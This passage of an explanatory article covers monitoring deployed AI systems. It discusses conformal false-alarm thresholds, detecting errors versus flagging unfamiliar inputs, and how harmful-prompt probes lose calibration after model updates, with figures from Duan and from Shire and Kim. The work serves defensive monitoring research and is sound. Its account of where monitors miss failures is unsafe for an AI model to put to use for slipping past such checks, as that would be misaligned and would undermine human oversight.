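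Checking each alarm again before acting on it can also raise precision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies that wait before responding. If a second detector had the same hit and false-alarm rates and made independent errors, requiring both to agree would raise precision from 6% to 29% but lower the hit rate from 63% to 40%. Real detectors seldom make independent errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

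### Thresholds with a known false-alarm rate

Since precision depends so much on false alarms, operators need some way to control them. A conformal threshold does this using only normal runs:

1. The operator sets aside n normal runs that played no part in fitting the detector, and scores them.
2. The operator picks α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
3. The threshold is the score at position k when the n scores are in ascending order, where k is (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up.
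4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if a run scores above the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 held-out runs and α is 5%, so k is 95. If a new normal run comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any anomaly score, whatever its distribution.

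The number of held-out normal runs limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs. Naagarajan and Streif's 10% threshold comes from 21 successful runs, two of which it flags. For a new successful run, the expected rate is about 3 in 22, or 14%. They also found that five successful runs were enough to keep the AUROC above 0.80. That may be enough for ranking, but even a threshold at the highest of the five scores would flag one new successful run in six.

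The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average in two ways. First, it averages over possible samples of held-out runs. With 99 runs, the threshold can be too low or too high, and the actual rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. Second, it averages over all kinds of normal run. If 5% of normal runs are refund requests and the detector gives them all the highest anomaly scores, it can flag every refund request and no other normal run and still meet the 5% bound.

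This bound doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any failures. A detector that gave every run a random score would also satisfy it, flagging 5% of good runs and 5% of failures. A conformal threshold therefore fixes the false-alarm rate in the precision formula but leaves the hit rate unknown.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The bound covers only future runs that resemble the held-out ones. A harmless request of a new kind may not resemble them, and it isn't obvious whether flagging it should count as a mistake. Guérin and colleagues argue that it should count as one if the system handles the request correctly. They want researchers to judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches rather than by how many unfamiliar inputs it flags.

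A detector can identify every unfamiliar input and still miss most of a model's errors. In an invented example, an image classifier mislabels 5% of 900 ordinary images and 20% of 100 brightened ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags all 100 brightened images and no others. It catches 20 errors and misses 45, so its hit rate for errors is 31% and its precision is 20%.

Guérin and colleagues tested this with two networks and 27 combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar images. In some combinations, the unfamiliar images showed new classes. In others, they were ordinary images that the team had brightened, blurred or pixelated, or had altered slightly to fool the network. The team could simulate a perfect detector because they knew which images were unfamiliar.

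When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, every alarm from the perfect detector marked a real error, because the network can't assign an image to a class it never learned. The detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

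They then compared six real monitors, and the two ways of judging gave different rankings. The boxes that Henzinger and colleagues fit around a classifier's activations caught the most errors, but this advantage did not show up in tests on unfamiliar images. For the other five monitors, the team used the thresholds with the best F1. Finding those thresholds requires labelled test data, so an operator would probably get somewhat worse results.

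If monitors are judged by the errors they catch, training images that the network misclassifies also no longer count as normal when fitting them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, a simple version of the boxes caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent across the tests, and it makes sense because one misplaced image can stretch a box a long way.

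Flagging an unfamiliar input can be worthwhile even when the model gets it right, because nobody has tested the model on such inputs and its next answer may be wrong. But the operator still has to handle these alarms, and a test that counts them as successes doesn't show how much work they add.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar requests would have let the airline agent's early hand-off through, because the customer's request was a standard one.

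### When people use the system differently

Even a well-chosen threshold can become wrong when people start using the system for something new. Chen and colleagues' detector raised many false alarms on new kinds of harmless answers, and FAIL-Detect did the same in altered scenes, because the new data broke the assumption behind each threshold and the limit on the false-alarm rate no longer held.

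Recalibrating the threshold on normal cases of the new kind restores the bound on false alarms. But if those cases score as high as real failures, the higher threshold will miss the failures too. The operator then has to refit the detector so that the new cases score lower, or add labels as Chen and colleagues did.

### Probes after a model update

The system can also change while its use stays the same. Companies often fine-tune a model, compress it or replace it with a newer version. A probe that reads the model's activations may then get different values for the same prompt.

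In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the updated models' activations. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

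Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of cases. The figure was 43% for fine-tuning with small added sets of weights and 54% for fine-tuning a quantised model. The probes for personal information were affected most, with a big drop in 57% of all their cases, compared with 8% for the probes for unsafe prompts.

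The information was usually still in the activations, but it had moved. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and used the results to map the new activations back to the positions the old probe was trained on. This repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

These tests measure ranking, but a threshold can fail even when the ranking is intact. The ten invented scores from the beginning had an AUROC of 0.76, and a threshold of 1.2 gave a false-alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 60%. If an update adds 0.25 to every score, the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 40% and a hit rate of 80%. If the update subtracts 0.35 instead, the rates are 0% and 40%. The AUROC stays at 0.76 in both cases because the order of the scores doesn't change.

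In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this in 16 updates between publicly available models. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed after the update. They also tested two of the updates on a second collection of prompts, which makes 18 cases. The table gives five of them.

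| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to Instruct | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to instruct | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
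| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of those averages because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 splits of the data.) The hit rate nearly doubled as well, so the probe was flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless. If 1% of prompts are harmful, these rates imply that precision fell from 28% to 5%.

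The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases. In another case, shown in the fourth row, it fell by about 95%. An operator might welcome fewer alarms, but the probe also caught half as many harmful prompts as before. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes needed attention.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine cases, most of which involved turning a base model into one that follows instructions. The other nine mainly covered later updates, where thresholds were more reliable. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of update. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

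They also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves on different data. The false-alarm rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 after 25 training steps on general instructions, and by a factor of about 10 after the same number of steps on a collection of safety examples. Further training did not make either worse. These results come from one training run per collection, but they suggest that safety training can shift the false-alarm rate of a probe that monitors the model. Shire and Kim suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

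### Checking and repairing a threshold

Most of the damage came from changes in the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the probe flags about 6% of harmless prompts.

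An operator can therefore look for damage by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread, as in this example. Across the layers they tested in the first group, this method flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well (94% and 89%). A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases.

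They tried several repairs that need no new labels. The next table gives results for the first nine cases. A value of 1 means the false-alarm rate is back at its 1% target.

| Repair | False-alarm rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| Set the threshold again on stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Flag the same share of live traffic as before, harmful share unchanged | 0.98–1.09 |
| The same, but the harmful share has risen from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
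| Rescale the activations to fit live traffic | 4.7–24 |
| Map the new activations back to the old ones | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 or 9 of the 9 cases, depending on the map |

Setting the threshold again on stored prompts is the simplest and most reliable repair, but it restores only the false-alarm rate. For the first Mistral update, the hit rate after this repair was 35%, compared with 40% before the update.

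The repairs that use live traffic fail for different reasons. A monitor that always flags the same share of traffic can't flag more when more of the traffic is harmful. Rescaling fails because the probe was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the average training prompt lay halfway between the two. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, but rescaling moves its average to that halfway point, and the probe then scores much more of it as suspicious.

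Mapping the activations back is the repair that worked in all of Duan's cases. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so an operator who uses this repair still has to check the threshold afterwards.

### What each monitor needs to stay accurate

Shire and Kim tested supervised probes, but a detector that measures distance from normal activations should face the same problem. If an update moves all the activations, even good runs will lie far from the old reference. Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild version of this by making the airline agent choose its words more randomly, without changing its weights. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference and rose back to 0.814 with a new one. They don't report the effect on the false-alarm rate, which may have changed more.

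| Monitor | After a harmless new use appears | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about the outcome | Rewrite the rule if a good outcome now looks different | Usually nothing, because the rule doesn't read activations |
| Detector trained on normal runs | Collect and verify runs of the new kind, then refit | Collect and verify runs by the new model, then refit and set the threshold again |
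| Probe trained on labelled failures | Check the false-alarm rate on the new use, and add labelled examples if it is too high | Rerun stored normal cases to set the threshold and stored failures to check the hit rate |

A probe that reads users' prompts takes relatively little work to maintain, because the same prompts can go through every new model. An agent's runs are harder to reuse, since a new model will take different actions and some of its runs will fail. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, about one run in ten succeeded. At that rate, an operator would need about 1,000 new runs to get the 99 successes that a 1% threshold requires, and would have to check the outcome of every run. For an agent that rarely fails, about 100 runs would be enough.

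After a model update, a team can use normal data to check whether its monitor's false-alarm rate has changed, but it needs examples of failures to check the hit rate. If it has labelled transcripts of early hand-offs, it can run them through the updated model and see whether the monitor still catches them. Nobody has such examples for a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet, so an update could halve the monitor's chance of catching it without changing the false-alarm rate.
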